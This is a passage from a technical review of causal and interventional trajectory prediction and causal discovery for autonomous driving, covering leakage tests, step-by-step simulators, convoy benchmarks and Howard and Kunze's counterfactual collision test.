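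According to Seff and colleagues, the better score comes largely from forecasts that make no sense as reactions. They describe a self-driving car stopped behind another vehicle. In recordings, when the rear car moves forward, the front one has nearly always moved too. If a planner tests a path that takes the rear car into the space the front car occupies, a model given the whole path can predict that the front car will move out of the way, when in reality the rear car would hit it. Seff and colleagues list Tolstaya and colleagues' model among those that may make this mistake.

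Average accuracy also gives harmless and dangerous errors the same weight. Wang and colleagues point out that a wrong forecast for a car veering away may not matter to the planner, while an equally wrong forecast for a car crossing the ego vehicle's path could be catastrophic. They also note that existing benchmarks typically test forecasts made without the ego vehicle's plan, so they don't measure how well a model predicts reactions to that plan.

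### Testing for leakage from the future

Tang and colleagues therefore propose a separate test that a model must pass before anyone compares its accuracy with other models'. If the ego vehicle's path is an intervention, what the vehicle does five seconds from now cannot affect what another driver does in the next two. The test measures how much the later parts of the ego path improve the forecast for those first two seconds. A noticeable improvement means that information is leaking from the future into the forecast.

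The measure is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are n segments of the ego path, and the winnings are the improvement in the forecast. Let ν(S) be the forecast's performance when the model receives only the real segments in the set S. The researchers fill in the other segments with paths sampled from a second model, which predicts the ego vehicle's movement without knowing its future. The value of segment i is then:

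φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [ν(S with i added) − ν(S)] / (n × C(n−1, |S|))

|S| is the number of segments in S, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size that leave out i. With three segments, the formula compares the forecast with and without segment i in four situations. The comparisons where the model has neither or both of the other segments count for a third each, and those where it has just one of them count for a sixth each.

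They applied the test to Trajectron++, a leading forecasting model at the time, on the nuScenes recordings. They split the six-second ego path into three two-second segments and measured the forecast error for the first two seconds only. The first segment reduced the average position error by 0.0148 metres, the second by 0.0049 and the third by 0.0044. So nearly 40% of the total improvement came from ego movements after the two seconds being measured.

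The cause was in the network's design. Trajectron++ feeds the ego path into the forecast one step at a time, which is harmless. It also compresses the whole path into a single summary and uses that to choose among broad patterns of behaviour before the forecast begins. When the researchers blocked this second route, the values for the later segments fell to zero on average. The effect on accuracy was uneven:

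| Version of Trajectron++ | Average error of the closest of six paths (m) | Final error of the closest of six paths (m) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the ego path | 1.73 | 4.02 | 1.86 |
| With the whole ego path | 1.61 | 3.76 | 1.61 |
| With the leak blocked | 1.61 | 3.72 | 1.77 |

Lower is better in every column. The negative log-likelihood is higher when the model gave less probability to what actually happened. Blocking the leak left the distance errors almost unchanged but removed about two thirds of the improvement in likelihood, so someone choosing a model by likelihood would have picked the one with the leak.

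The leak was small, averaging about a centimetre of position error, but it varied greatly between scenes. Tang and colleagues expect it to matter mainly in highly interactive situations, which make up a small part of real traffic. They did not test whether the leak made a planner's decisions worse. A model that ignored the ego path altogether would also pass the test, because it would show no leakage. Tang and colleagues call passing the test only a basic requirement for a good interventional model.

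### Predicting one step at a time

The remedy is to build the forecast step by step, so that each simulated road user reacts only to what has already happened. Some models of this kind were published before the objection was raised. *PRECOG* (2019) predicts how others will respond when one vehicle heads for a chosen goal. Tang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Multiple Futures Prediction*, predict every road user's next position from everyone's previous ones, typically at intervals of about a tenth of a second. They can also fix one car's path and use the model to generate everyone else's, which they call a hypothetical rollout.

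Tang and colleagues point out that some of these earlier models unintentionally computed something close to the interventional forecast. Their developers wanted the conditional distribution, but calculating it exactly would have been impractical, so they forced the ego vehicle to follow its path and let the others react, which amounts to an intervention. The terms are still used loosely. For example, *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) overwrites the ego vehicle's predicted moves with its planned ones at each step and calls this "exact conditioning", although the procedure leaves out the factor that distinguishes conditional from interventional prediction.

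In each half-second step, MotionLM selects one of 169 possible movements for each road user, based on the scene and everyone's earlier movements. It selects each movement without using the other road users' movements from the same step. Seff and colleagues justify this by noting that drivers generally need at least half a second to lift off the accelerator when a vehicle ahead brakes. For a what-if query, the planner fixes the ego vehicle's movements and the model generates only the others'. In one scene, the model predicts that a pedestrian will cross the road, but when given a car's turn as a query, it predicts that the pedestrian will wait.

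Letting simulated road users observe one another also makes the forecasts more consistent. In a version of MotionLM where they could not, the predicted paths collided 38% more often.

In *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to a junction where every car must stop and the first to arrive goes first. One car is waiting to turn right, and an oncoming car is waiting to turn left into the same exit. If the right-turning car goes, the simulated oncoming car slows down and gives way. If the right-turning car brakes for five seconds, the oncoming car crosses, and a third car behind it gets moving sooner. The two forecasts are similar for two seconds and then diverge. In the recording, the right-turning car went, much as in the first forecast, so there is no recording of what would have happened if it had braked.

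When a model predicts in steps, each step builds on the errors of the previous ones. As a baseline, Konstantinidis and colleagues trained a driver model by behavioural cloning. After ten seconds, 10.6% of the drivers it simulated had collided and 5.9% had left the road. They trained their own model in simulation, using a second network that rewarded behaviour it could not distinguish from real driving. With this model, 0.65% collided and 0.23% left the road. The position errors differed much less, at 14.4 metres for the baseline and 13.6 metres for their own model, so even the better model is poor at predicting exactly where a car will be in ten seconds.

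When a planner compares several plans, its forecasts of other road users must be identical for as long as the plans are. Chen, Karkus and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models*, call this causal consistency. For example, if two plans both creep forward for two seconds before they differ, the predicted behaviour of others must be the same for those two seconds. A model that encodes each plan as a whole can violate causal consistency. A model that predicts stage by stage satisfies it, provided that any random choices are the same for both plans. Without it, one plan could look safer than the other because other drivers appear to respond to a manoeuvre that hasn't started yet.

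### Leaks inside step-by-step models

A simulation that runs step by step can still leak information about the future if its simulated drivers have access to one another's plans. *CaFe* (Tung, Phoolari and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in traffic simulators that take written instructions. For example, a test engineer might tell one simulated car to cut in late to see how the car behind responds. If the instruction leaks to the car behind, that car slows down before the cut-in begins, and the dangerous situation never arises.

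Their test runs each scene twice. In the first run, some cars receive instructions. In the second, the researchers remove the instructions, make those cars repeat exactly the same movements, and keep all the random numbers the same. The other cars see identical traffic in both runs, so they should behave identically, and any difference in their behaviour is a leak.

Tung and colleagues recreated how published simulators share information and tested these methods on 1,000 scenes. They measured the share of nearby moving cars without instructions whose positions differed by more than half a metre between two runs. After eight seconds, this share was 83% when every car could read every instruction, and still 27% when each instruction was private but cars could read one another's planned movements. It was 23% for ECoSim, a published simulator that they tested without modification.

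The CaFe simulator had no measurable leakage of one car's plans to another. It makes a second forecast of the whole scene without any instructions, and each car sees only this public forecast of the others. A car can therefore still anticipate a turn when another car slows down and lines up for it. A simpler version, in which cars saw only past movements and had no forecast of one another, did not leak either, but 10.4% of its cars collided, compared with 4.8% for CaFe. CaFe's realism score was 0.763, the same as the version in which cars could read one another's plans, so closing the leak did not make the traffic less realistic by this measure.

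*Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes a model that needs only a rough future path for the ego vehicle, such as a left turn inferred from its indicator. Other drivers can respond to anything they can see, including the indicator, so a prediction may legitimately assume they know about a signalled turn. But if the planner supplies the same rough path without signalling, the model can predict their behaviour as if they already knew about the turn.

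### Hidden confounders remain

Step-by-step prediction stops the ego vehicle's future moves from influencing the forecast of earlier reactions, but the model can still treat the vehicle's past moves as evidence about something hidden. In the earlier merge example, a step-by-step model trained on human merges would use only past moves and yet predict a yield probability of 0.895 once the planner's car begins to move over, when the true probability is 0.675.

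Seff and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They describe their method as approximating an intervention "in the absence of confounders" and do not claim that MotionLM models causal relationships directly.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) gives a theorem that if the recorded decision-maker does not always follow a given sequence of actions, then without further assumptions, even unlimited data do not determine what would happen if that sequence were imposed. The usual assumption is that the data contain every common cause of the actions and their outcomes. Researchers can sometimes guarantee this by controlling data collection, for instance by choosing actions at random, but not for merges already recorded from human drivers.

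The recordings also contain little evidence about manoeuvres that people rarely attempt, but a planner may query the model with paths unlike any of those recorded. Tang and colleagues recommend adding a detector for unfamiliar plans, so that the planner does not choose a manoeuvre just because the model is wrong about it.

A simulator can supply the missing outcomes. In *BranchDrive*, Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon (2026) chose 606 decision points in the CARLA driving simulator. At each one, they recorded what happened when the car drove normally and when it carried out each of twelve alternatives, such as braking or steering left, for 2.5 seconds. The researchers set these actions, so no driver's hidden reasons influenced them. But the surrounding traffic is simulated, and each run restarts the route instead of restoring the exact state of the scene, so the researchers do not claim to measure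 exact causal effects. They also trained a model to predict the results of each action, including how close the car would come to other road users. Its predictions helped to rank the options, but the safety margin they added to allow for its errors in predicted distance ruled out all twelve alternatives at every decision point.

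## Finding out from recorded traffic which driver influences which

The forecasting models described so far take all nearby road users as input and leave the network to learn who reacts to whom. Causal discovery instead infers explicitly from data which variables influence which. A planner could use the result to focus on the drivers its own moves will affect, and an investigator could use it to explain a crash.

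The input to these methods is a table with a row for each moment, typically ten per second, and a column for each vehicle's speed or acceleration. The output is a graph with a node for each vehicle. An arrow from car A to car B with a lag of 0.8 seconds means that a change in A's speed affects B's speed 0.8 seconds later. Researchers often drop the lags at the end and keep a summary graph, which has an arrow from A to B if A influences B at any lag up to a chosen maximum. They call these methods observational because nobody intervenes in the traffic.

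### How the methods decide on a link

The economist Clive Granger proposed the oldest of these tests in 1969. It assumes that a cause contains information about its effect that the effect's own past does not. To test whether car x influences car y, an analyst fits two linear models of y's speed at time t:

Restricted: yₜ = a₁yₜ₋₁ + … + a_τ yₜ₋τ + εₜ

Full: yₜ = a₁yₜ₋₁ + … + a_τ yₜ₋τ + b₁xₜ₋₁ + … + b_τ xₜ₋τ + εₜ

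Here τ is the longest lag, ε is random noise, and the fit chooses the coefficients a and b. The full model always fits at least as well because it has more coefficients, so the test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. With RSS for the sum of squared errors and n for the number of time steps fitted:

F = [(RSS_restricted − RSS_full) / τ] / [RSS_full / (n − 2τ)]

If F is large enough, the analyst draws an arrow from x to y. In Pearl's terms, the arrow still shows association, since the test measures only how well x predicts y.

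The pairwise version compares two cars at a time. In a queue where A's braking makes B brake and B's braking makes C brake, it tends to produce a false direct link from A to C. The multivariate version includes every recorded car in both models, except that the restricted one omits x. Once B is in the model, A adds little to the prediction of C, so the false link should disappear. Two other methods, NAVAR and TCDF, use neural networks instead of linear models.

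Constraint-based methods start with every possible link and delete the ones the data don't support. They remove the link between two cars if the cars' speeds are statistically independent, or become independent after accounting for neighbouring cars in the graph. They then use fixed rules to determine the direction of as many remaining links as possible. PCMCI adapts this procedure to time series, where each car's speed depends heavily on its own past. Another version, tsFCI, adds rules for unrecorded common causes.

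Noise-based methods rely on an asymmetry: if x influences y, random disturbances in x show up later in y, but not the other way round. TiMINo predicts each car's time series from the others and checks whether the prediction errors are independent of the series used to make the prediction. It puts the car with the most independent errors last in the causal order, repeats this with the remaining cars, and then removes unnecessary links. VAR-LiNGAM uses the same asymmetry but works only if the noise doesn't follow a bell curve.

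DYNOTEARS treats the search as an optimisation problem. It fits one linear model to all cars and lags at once, and for lagged links it chooses the weights w that minimise:

(1/2n) Σₜ Σᵢ (xᵢ,ₜ − Σₗ Σⱼ wᵢⱼₗ xⱼ,ₜ₋ₗ)² + β Σ |w|

The first term is the prediction error, and the second pushes unnecessary weights towards zero. Every weight above a threshold becomes an arrow from car j to car i at lag l.

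### How a traffic light produces a false link

Most of these methods can go wrong if the table leaves out a common cause. Suppose that cars A and B approach a junction from opposite directions, and that the light turns red for both at random, in 2% of seconds. A brakes one second later with probability 0.9. B is further away and brakes two seconds later, also with probability 0.9. Neither brakes for any other reason, and the drivers ignore each other. (The figures are invented.)

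An analyst who records only the braking finds that B brakes in 1.8% of all seconds, but in 90% of the seconds that follow braking by A. B's own past braking doesn't help predict when it will brake next. Using a Granger test, the analyst therefore finds a strong link from A to B and none from B to A, and longer recordings make this result look more certain. But if A were made to brake at random moments, B would still brake in only 1.8% of the seconds that follow.

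Adding a column for the light solves the problem. Two seconds after the light changes, B brakes in 90% of cases whether or not A braked, so A's braking no longer improves the prediction. Howard (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference for Autonomous-Agent Interactions*, points out that a speed sign can also make one driver appear to influence another, because several cars slow down one after another as they reach it. Lights and signs are easy to record, unlike the other driver's readiness to make room, which was the confounder in the earlier merge example.

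### The convoy benchmark

Howard and Kunze (2023), in *Evaluating Temporal Observation-Based Causal Discovery Techniques Applied to Road Driver Behaviour*, tested ten methods on a deliberately simple scene. Two cars drive in convoy, and a third car has nothing to do with them. At some point the lead car clearly speeds up or slows down, and the car behind does the same. The correct graph has one arrow, from the lead car to its follower. The scenes came from three sources:

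- The researchers picked 50 scenes by hand from the Lyft Level 5 recordings, now called Woven, which 20 self-driving cars made in Palo Alto, California.
- They extracted 3,395 scenes automatically from highD, a collection of drone footage of German motorways.
- They simulated scenes of 50 to 70 seconds in which the lead car acts 12 times and the follower always reacts after half a second.

Precision is the share of reported links that are real, and recall is the share of real links that the method reports. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high:

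F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A method that reports three links, including the only real one, has a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.5. The researchers calculated these scores for each scene and averaged them.

Multivariate Granger and TiMINo came close to a perfect score of 1 on the simulated scenes. On real recordings, DYNOTEARS did best, with an F1 of about 0.565, which Howard and Kunze call unacceptable for driving. Tossing a coin for each of the six possible arrows would score about 0.24 on average. *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* (Howard and Kunze, 2023) proposes simulating drivers' alternative decisions instead, and reports that DYNOTEARS scored only about 0.2 above random guessing on highD.

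Howard later repeated the benchmark with stricter rules for choosing highD scenes, which left 115. Both convoy cars had to vary their speed by more than 20%, and the follower had to come within 10 metres of the lead car. Scenes could now include several unrelated cars, one in each of the other lanes. Since the automatic selection could not tell which car was reacting to the other, a highD link counted as correct in either direction.

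| Method | Woven precision | Woven recall | Woven F1 | highD precision | highD recall | highD F1 | Simulated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DYNOTEARS | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| TiMINo | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| NAVAR | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| tsFCI | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Pairwise Granger | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
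| Multivariate Granger | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Random guessing | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| PCMCI | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| CD-NOD | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| VAR-LiNGAM | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| TCDF | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

These results use each method's best setting for each dataset. They slightly overstate how well the methods would perform in practice, because nobody would know the best setting in advance.

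On the three-car Woven scenes, linking every pair of cars without looking at the data would score 0.50. Multivariate Granger seems to do almost that, with a recall of 0.94 and a precision of about a third. Only DYNOTEARS, TiMINo and NAVAR score well above 0.50, and four of the ten methods do worse than coin tosses. This comparison assumes that a Woven link also counts in either direction. Howard describes the Woven scoring as directional, but in the table coin tosses find the real link in 75% of the scenes, which is the chance of joining the right pair in at least one direction. If direction counted, they would find it in only half.

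The highD scores are lower partly because those scenes contain more cars. Random guessing has a precision of 0.06 there, which implies that only about one pair in 17 is really linked, compared with one in three on Woven. F1 scores from the two datasets are therefore not comparable. Howard suggests that scene selection also matters, because a person choosing scenes by hand tends to pick obvious reactions, such as braking to a stop, while automatic selection also includes subtle ones. Even allowing for this, the great majority of the links that DYNOTEARS reports on highD are false.

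### Why real traffic is harder than simulated traffic

Most of the methods assume stationarity, meaning that a link stays the same throughout the recording. But human reaction times vary, and links between drivers can appear, vanish or reverse within seconds. Howard describes a convoy in which the lead car brakes and the follower slows down in response. The follower then starts to tailgate, and the lead car speeds up to get away. A single arrow with a fixed lag cannot represent both reactions. CD-NOD is designed for relationships that change over time, but it tracks only changes in how a link works and misses when links appear, disappear or change direction.

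Interactions are also rare. Howard and Kunze note that a real scene typically lasts 30 seconds or less and contains a few interactions at most, whereas each simulated scene contains 12. The rest of the time, both cars may be driving at a steady speed, which gives no evidence of whether one would react to the other.

Short recordings can also contain too little data to test for influence. A 10-second scene, the shortest in the benchmark, has 100 rows. With a maximum lag of 2.5 seconds, the first 25 rows lack a full history, which leaves 75 to fit. A full pairwise Granger model has 50 coefficients. A model with all three cars has 75, enough to reproduce the 75 rows perfectly even if no driver influences another. Using fewer lags avoids this but risks missing slow reactions. A longer recording would help only if the same drivers kept interacting in the same way.

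Howard and Kunze tried a version of PCMCI that can detect non-linear relationships, but each run took almost half an hour, so they used a linear test instead.

The benchmark does not show how much each of these problems contributes, because the simulated scenes differ from the real ones in reaction times, number of interactions and length all at once. Real recordings also contain different noise, and the simulated follower obeys a simple rule with a fixed delay, which is close to what the linear methods assume. Simulating scenes with variable reaction times, or with two interactions instead of 12, would help separate the causes.

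### Simulated scenes with known links

Recorded traffic doesn't include the true causal links between drivers. Howard and Kunze inferred them from who was driving behind whom, and the labels in *Causal Agents* came from human judgement. In a simulator, developers can specify the links. McDuff, Song and colleagues (2021) built *CausalCity*, a simulated city, for this purpose, with junctions, traffic lights, and scenes of 4, 8 or 12 cars.

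Two neural networks that infer links between moving objects were tested on 5,000 simple generated scenes, where cars move at a constant speed and there are no traffic lights, and 5,000 realistic ones, where cars brake for one another and stop at red lights. Both networks generally identified links less accurately in the realistic scenes. Accuracy also fell as the number of cars rose, and improved when a larger share of the cars had links.

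These results depend on an odd definition of a link. McDuff and colleagues call two cars linked if both receive the same list of turns and lane changes and one starts ahead of the other. If the leader vanished, the follower would still drive the same route, so the shared list plays the same role as the traffic light in the earlier example. Every car also brakes when it approaches a slower one, so one car can react to another even when the dataset labels them as unrelated. Researchers can run a better test in the simulator by restarting a scene from the same position, changing what one car does and seeing which cars respond.

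### Observational methods of 2025 and 2026

Newer observational methods have not yet been shown to identify drivers' reactions more accurately than older ones. Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025) still used multivariate Granger, TiMINo and DYNOTEARS as the observational methods for comparison in *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (2026), a study of how pairs of vehicles interact, notes that researchers seldom examine how the dependence between two vehicles develops within an encounter. They usually identify interactions to improve forecasts. For example, the forecasting model M2I divides each interacting pair into an influencer and a reactor, then predicts the reactor's path from the influencer's.

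Several recent studies apply causal discovery to traffic without looking for links between drivers. *UnCLe* (2025) presents a method for finding links that change over time. Its traffic tests use 207 speed sensors on one road network and 325 on another. As expected, most of the links it finds join neighbouring sensors. But it had 10,240 data points, about a hundred times as many as a 10-second convoy scene provides.

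*From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (2026) learns a graph of the variables that lead up to a lane change, such as traffic density, gaps and relative speeds. The graph's plausibility is weak evidence that the method works, because the researchers ruled out some arrows in advance, including any that start from the lane change itself. The graph also links the gap and the relative speed to the time to collision, which is calculated from those two numbers. *teLLMe Why (Ain't Nothing but a Jam)* (2026) applies a constraint-based method to a table of events from dashcam videos. It repeats the analysis on resampled data to see which links are stable, but its variables describe whole scenes rather than individual drivers, such as the number of vehicles detected per minute.

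Peng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Joint State and Topology Estimation of Nonlinear Networks via Koopman Lifting*, come closest to the original problem. Their method updates its estimate of who influences whom with each new measurement, so the links can change over time. Its guarantees require, among other things, that the measured movements vary enough to reveal the links, and the movements of cars at a steady speed often don't. They tested the method on simulated networks, a gene-regulation benchmark and recordings of traffic on the US-101 motorway, and they present the traffic experiment as an illustration of how it behaves in practice.

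## Testing for influence by simulating different decisions

Observational methods need many examples of one driver reacting to another, and a short recording may contain only one. Howard and Kunze try to infer influence from that single example. Suppose that a car brakes and the car behind it brakes a second later. The front car's braking was probably the cause if the driver behind would have hit the front car without braking, and would have had no reason to brake had the front car kept its speed. Howard and Kunze test this by replaying the scene in a simulator with one decision changed, since the real scene can't be replayed.

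### From speed traces to decisions

The method looks for links between decisions instead of links between speeds. In Howard's example of a convoy, an analyst could report that the rear car's speed follows the front car's with a lag of one second, but this has to hold for the whole recording. The analyst could instead report that the rear car braked at five seconds because the front car braked at four, which remains true however the drivers react to each other later.

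Howard and Kunze assume that a driver picks a target speed and a time by which to reach it, then accelerates or brakes to get there. The target is the decision. Recordings contain only the resulting movements, so the researchers infer the decisions from each car's acceleration:

1. A decision may start when the car begins to accelerate or brake at more than 0.2 m/s².
2. It may end when the acceleration or braking drops below 0.2 m/s² again.
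3. It counts if the start and end are at least 1 second apart and the speed differs by at least 1 m/s between them. If not, the program tries the next possible end.

The speed at the end of the change becomes the target. If a car slows from 25 to 15 metres per second over four seconds, the program records a decision at the start of those four seconds to reach 15 metres per second by the end. For a car with no qualifying change, it records a single decision to keep the initial speed. Howard and Kunze chose these thresholds in preliminary trials and left a formal evaluation for later.

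Every decision by one driver is then a possible cause of every later decision by another driver. We call the suspected cause C and the suspected effect E.

### Four versions of the same scene

The simulator treats cars as rectangles moving on a flat surface. At each step, a car accelerates at the rate that would bring it to its target speed on time:

acceleration = (target speed − current speed) / time remaining

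If the researchers remove a decision, the car keeps pursuing its previous target. For each pair of decisions, C and E, they simulate four versions of the scene: as it happened, without E, without C, and without either.

The aim is to find out whether C was necessary for E, meaning that E would not have happened without C. The simulator has no access to the second driver's thoughts, so Howard and Kunze judge this by the driver's interests. They count C as a cause if E was in the driver's interest after C but would not have been without C.

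They tried two ways of measuring this benefit. One is a reward between 0 and 1, calculated for the second driver at every moment:

R = (1 − e^(−TTC)) × (0 after a collision, otherwise 1) × (1 − 0.5e^(−0.1v))

TTC is the time to collision in seconds, and v is the car's speed in metres per second. The reward is therefore low when a crash is close, zero after one, and slightly higher at higher speeds. The researchers take the lowest reward after E in each simulation and combine the four values:

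δ = [R(C, E) − R(C, no E)] + [R(no C, no E) − R(no C, E)]

The left bracket is how much the driver gained from E after C happened, and the right bracket is how much the driver would have lost from E without C. The method reports a link if δ reaches a chosen threshold.

The other measure depends only on whether the two cars collide with each other after E, and Howard and Kunze call it agency because drivers who have crashed can no longer carry out their decisions.

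An invented example illustrates both measures. Two cars travel at 25 metres per second, 20 metres apart. The front car slows to 15 metres per second over four seconds (C). One second after the front car starts slowing, the rear car begins the same manoeuvre (E).

| Simulated version | Gap between the cars | Do they crash? | Rear driver's lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both brake, as recorded | Shrinks to 10 m | No | 0.89 |
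| Only the front car brakes (no E) | Closes after 4 s | Yes | 0 |
| Only the rear car brakes (no C) | Grows | No | 0.89 |
| Neither brakes | Stays at 20 m | No | 0.96 |

Braking left the rear driver 0.89 better off once the front car had braked, but would have left them 0.07 worse off if the front car had kept its speed, so δ is 0.96. The collision test also indicates a link, because the rear driver had to brake to avoid a crash but would not have had to if the front car had kept its speed. Howard and Kunze call this the active pattern, in which C forces E.

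In the passive pattern, C makes E possible. For example, the front car speeds up and the rear car then speeds up too. If the rear car had sped up while the front car kept its old speed, they would have crashed.

The collision test does not count the decisions as linked if the cars would also have crashed with neither decision. This is sensible because a rear driver who is already closing in too fast has to brake whatever the front driver does, but the method therefore misses cases where the front car's braking only made the rear driver brake harder. The full rule is that the decisions are linked if the cars stay apart when both happen and when neither does, but crash in at least one of the simulations where only one happens.

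A hybrid test reports a link if either the collision test or the reward test does, unless the cars fit one of the excluded patterns.

### Scores on motorway scenes

Howard and Kunze tested all three versions on 3,396 convoy scenes from highD. With the best threshold for each version, the average F1 was 0.649 for the collision test, 0.643 for the hybrid and 0.514 for the reward. The collision test and the hybrid scored about 0.2 higher than DYNOTEARS, the best observational method. Analysing a scene took 3.16 seconds on average, compared with 0.41 seconds for DYNOTEARS and 6.63 seconds for multivariate Granger.

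For the thesis, Howard repeated the test on the 115 highD scenes that met stricter selection rules:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision test | 0.887 | 0.896 | 0.837 |
| Hybrid | 0.790 | 0.896 | 0.773 |
| Reward | 0.333 | 0.904 | 0.420 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.118 | 0.800 | 0.197 |
| Random guessing | 0.060 | 0.800 | 0.110 |

The running text of the thesis gives somewhat different peaks, including 0.851 for the collision test, but in the same order. The collision test's F1 is lower than both its precision and its recall because Howard excludes scenes with no reported links from the average precision but counts them as zero in the F1. The stricter rules select cars that follow closely and change speed a lot, which makes a simulated crash more likely when one of them fails to react, so the rise from 0.649 to 0.837 isn't evidence that the method improved.

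The reward found barely more real links than the collision test, although Howard and Kunze had expected it to catch subtle cases that the collision test would miss. Each of the 115 scenes has one real link, and the recall figures mean that the reward found it in 104 scenes and the collision test in 103. The reward also reported many more false links. About one in three of the links it reported were real, compared with about nine in ten for the collision test. The hybrid did best at the highest threshold, where the reward had the least influence on it.

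Howard's explanation is that one fixed formula cannot describe what every driver wants and leaves out reckless or angry driving. The collision test assumes only that drivers try not to crash, which is nearly always true. It also counts only crashes between the two cars, whereas the reward falls if the second driver has a problem with any road user.

Side effects in the simulation are probably part of the explanation too, along with a poor model of drivers' motives. If removing C doesn't change the second driver's simulated future, the two brackets in the formula cancel and δ is exactly zero, whatever the driver wants. Yet in one scene, at a threshold of 0.5, the reward test linked every unrelated car to the rear car of the convoy. Removing an unrelated driver's decision must therefore have changed the rear driver's simulated future enough to alter the reward considerably.

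### What the scores leave untested

A much simpler rule, linking any two cars in the same lane, would beat all of these methods on the 115 scenes with an F1 of 1. This is because only the two convoy cars share a lane, and a link in either direction counts as correct.

The collision test comes close to applying this rule. Its simulator uses each car's position, and a car that fails to brake will hit the car ahead, not one in another lane. The observational methods received only speeds or accelerations. Part of the large gap between the collision test and DYNOTEARS therefore comes from this extra information, and the benchmark cannot show how much comes from simulating decisions.

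The labels rest on the same assumption as the test. In Howard's description of the convoy, the rear car is "also forced to brake" when the front car does. That is plausible at 10 metres, but nobody verified it for each driver. If both drivers saw a queue ahead and braked for it independently, the rear driver would still have hit the front car by not braking, so the collision test can report a link between them. A common cause can therefore mislead this method too, and because the label agrees with the test, the benchmark would count the mistake as correct. Verifying the answer requires a simulated scene, because real driving records only one outcome per episode, as *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out.

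The simulated drivers also don't respond to the changed scene. In one of Howard's examples, a car brakes for the vehicle ahead, and the car behind then brakes too. When the simulator removes the first car's braking, that car hits the vehicle ahead. Both tests still find the expected link (the reward test does so at any threshold up to 0.69), but they compare the recording with a collision that a real driver would almost certainly have avoided by braking a moment later.

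Howard's most serious objection is that the link is "not strictly causal". The simulations set E by hand, which deletes any arrow from C to E, so they do not show what the second driver would have chosen without C. They show whether the recorded choice would still have been good. Inferring the driver's actual reasons from this requires assuming that drivers do what is good for them. Howard considers the method closer to game theory than to causal inference.

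All the test scenes are on straight stretches of motorway, and in the 115 stricter ones nobody changes lanes. Howard and Kunze list merging, overtaking and convoys of three cars among the cases still to test. A drone filmed the vehicles from above, so none of the links between them concerns an ego vehicle's own decision.

The method would be even harder to use while driving. Howard and Kunze consider three or four seconds fast enough to keep a causal model up to date, since a scene lasts 10 to 30 seconds. But the program can determine a driver's target speed only once the driver has reached it, and Howard is unsure how to extract decisions during a drive. A planner considering a merge needs a forecast before the other driver responds. Howard and Kunze accept that their method does not specify how a vehicle should use the links in its future decisions, which limits it to analysing past events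 such as accidents.

### A causal model that cars can enter and leave

Simulating what the second driver would have chosen requires a model of how that driver chooses. Howard and Kunze therefore used structural causal models. Such a model is a causal graph with an equation for each variable that calculates its value from its direct causes and from random factors outside the model.

These models are awkward to use for traffic. They usually contain a separate copy of every variable for each time step, so they grow as the scene gets longer. They also have a fixed set of variables, while cars keep entering and leaving the scene. Howard and Kunze (2025) propose ways around both problems in *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction*.

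The model uses a single variable for a quantity such as a car's position, together with a clock. When an equation needs the position one step earlier, the model sets the clock back, looks up the stored value and sets the clock forward again, so the graph stays the same size however long the scene lasts.

Each car also has an entry time and an exit time, and contributes nothing outside that interval. These times let the latest version of the model describe every earlier moment correctly. Suppose a red and a green car are present at first, a blue car arrives, and the red car then leaves. Without entry and exit times, the final graph would omit the red car, so it couldn't be used to analyse the start of the scene.

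Howard proves this by induction. The base case holds because the first version has no earlier moments that could be wrong. Adding a car doesn't affect the past, because the car contributes nothing before its entry time. When a car leaves, the model stops updating its exit time, so the car is absent from then on but remains in the earlier steps.

The model contains a planner for each driver. The planner simulates the result of different combinations of target speed, lane and arrival time, and picks the combination with the highest reward. An analyst can therefore measure how one driver reacts to another by removing the other driver's decision and using the model to work out what the first driver would do instead.

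To demonstrate the model on a crash, Howard had to create one, because the highD recordings contain none as far as Howard knows. Howard altered a recorded scene so that one car changed lanes into another that had just braked. Simulations without the lane change produced no crash. Simulations without the braking produced a collision whether or not the lane change happened, because the car that should have braked ran into another vehicle. Howard attributes the crash to the lane change using the "but-for" test from the courts, under which an act counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. This answer is right, but it was easy to reach because Howard had inserted the lane change.

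### Working out what each driver wanted

A planner needs a reward, and the fixed reward had performed badly. Howard and colleagues therefore estimate a separate reward for each decision. It is a weighted sum of five measures, plus a constant:

- a preference for moving to one side or the other
- the distance to the car ahead, up to a gap of two seconds
- high speed
- low speed
- avoiding a collision

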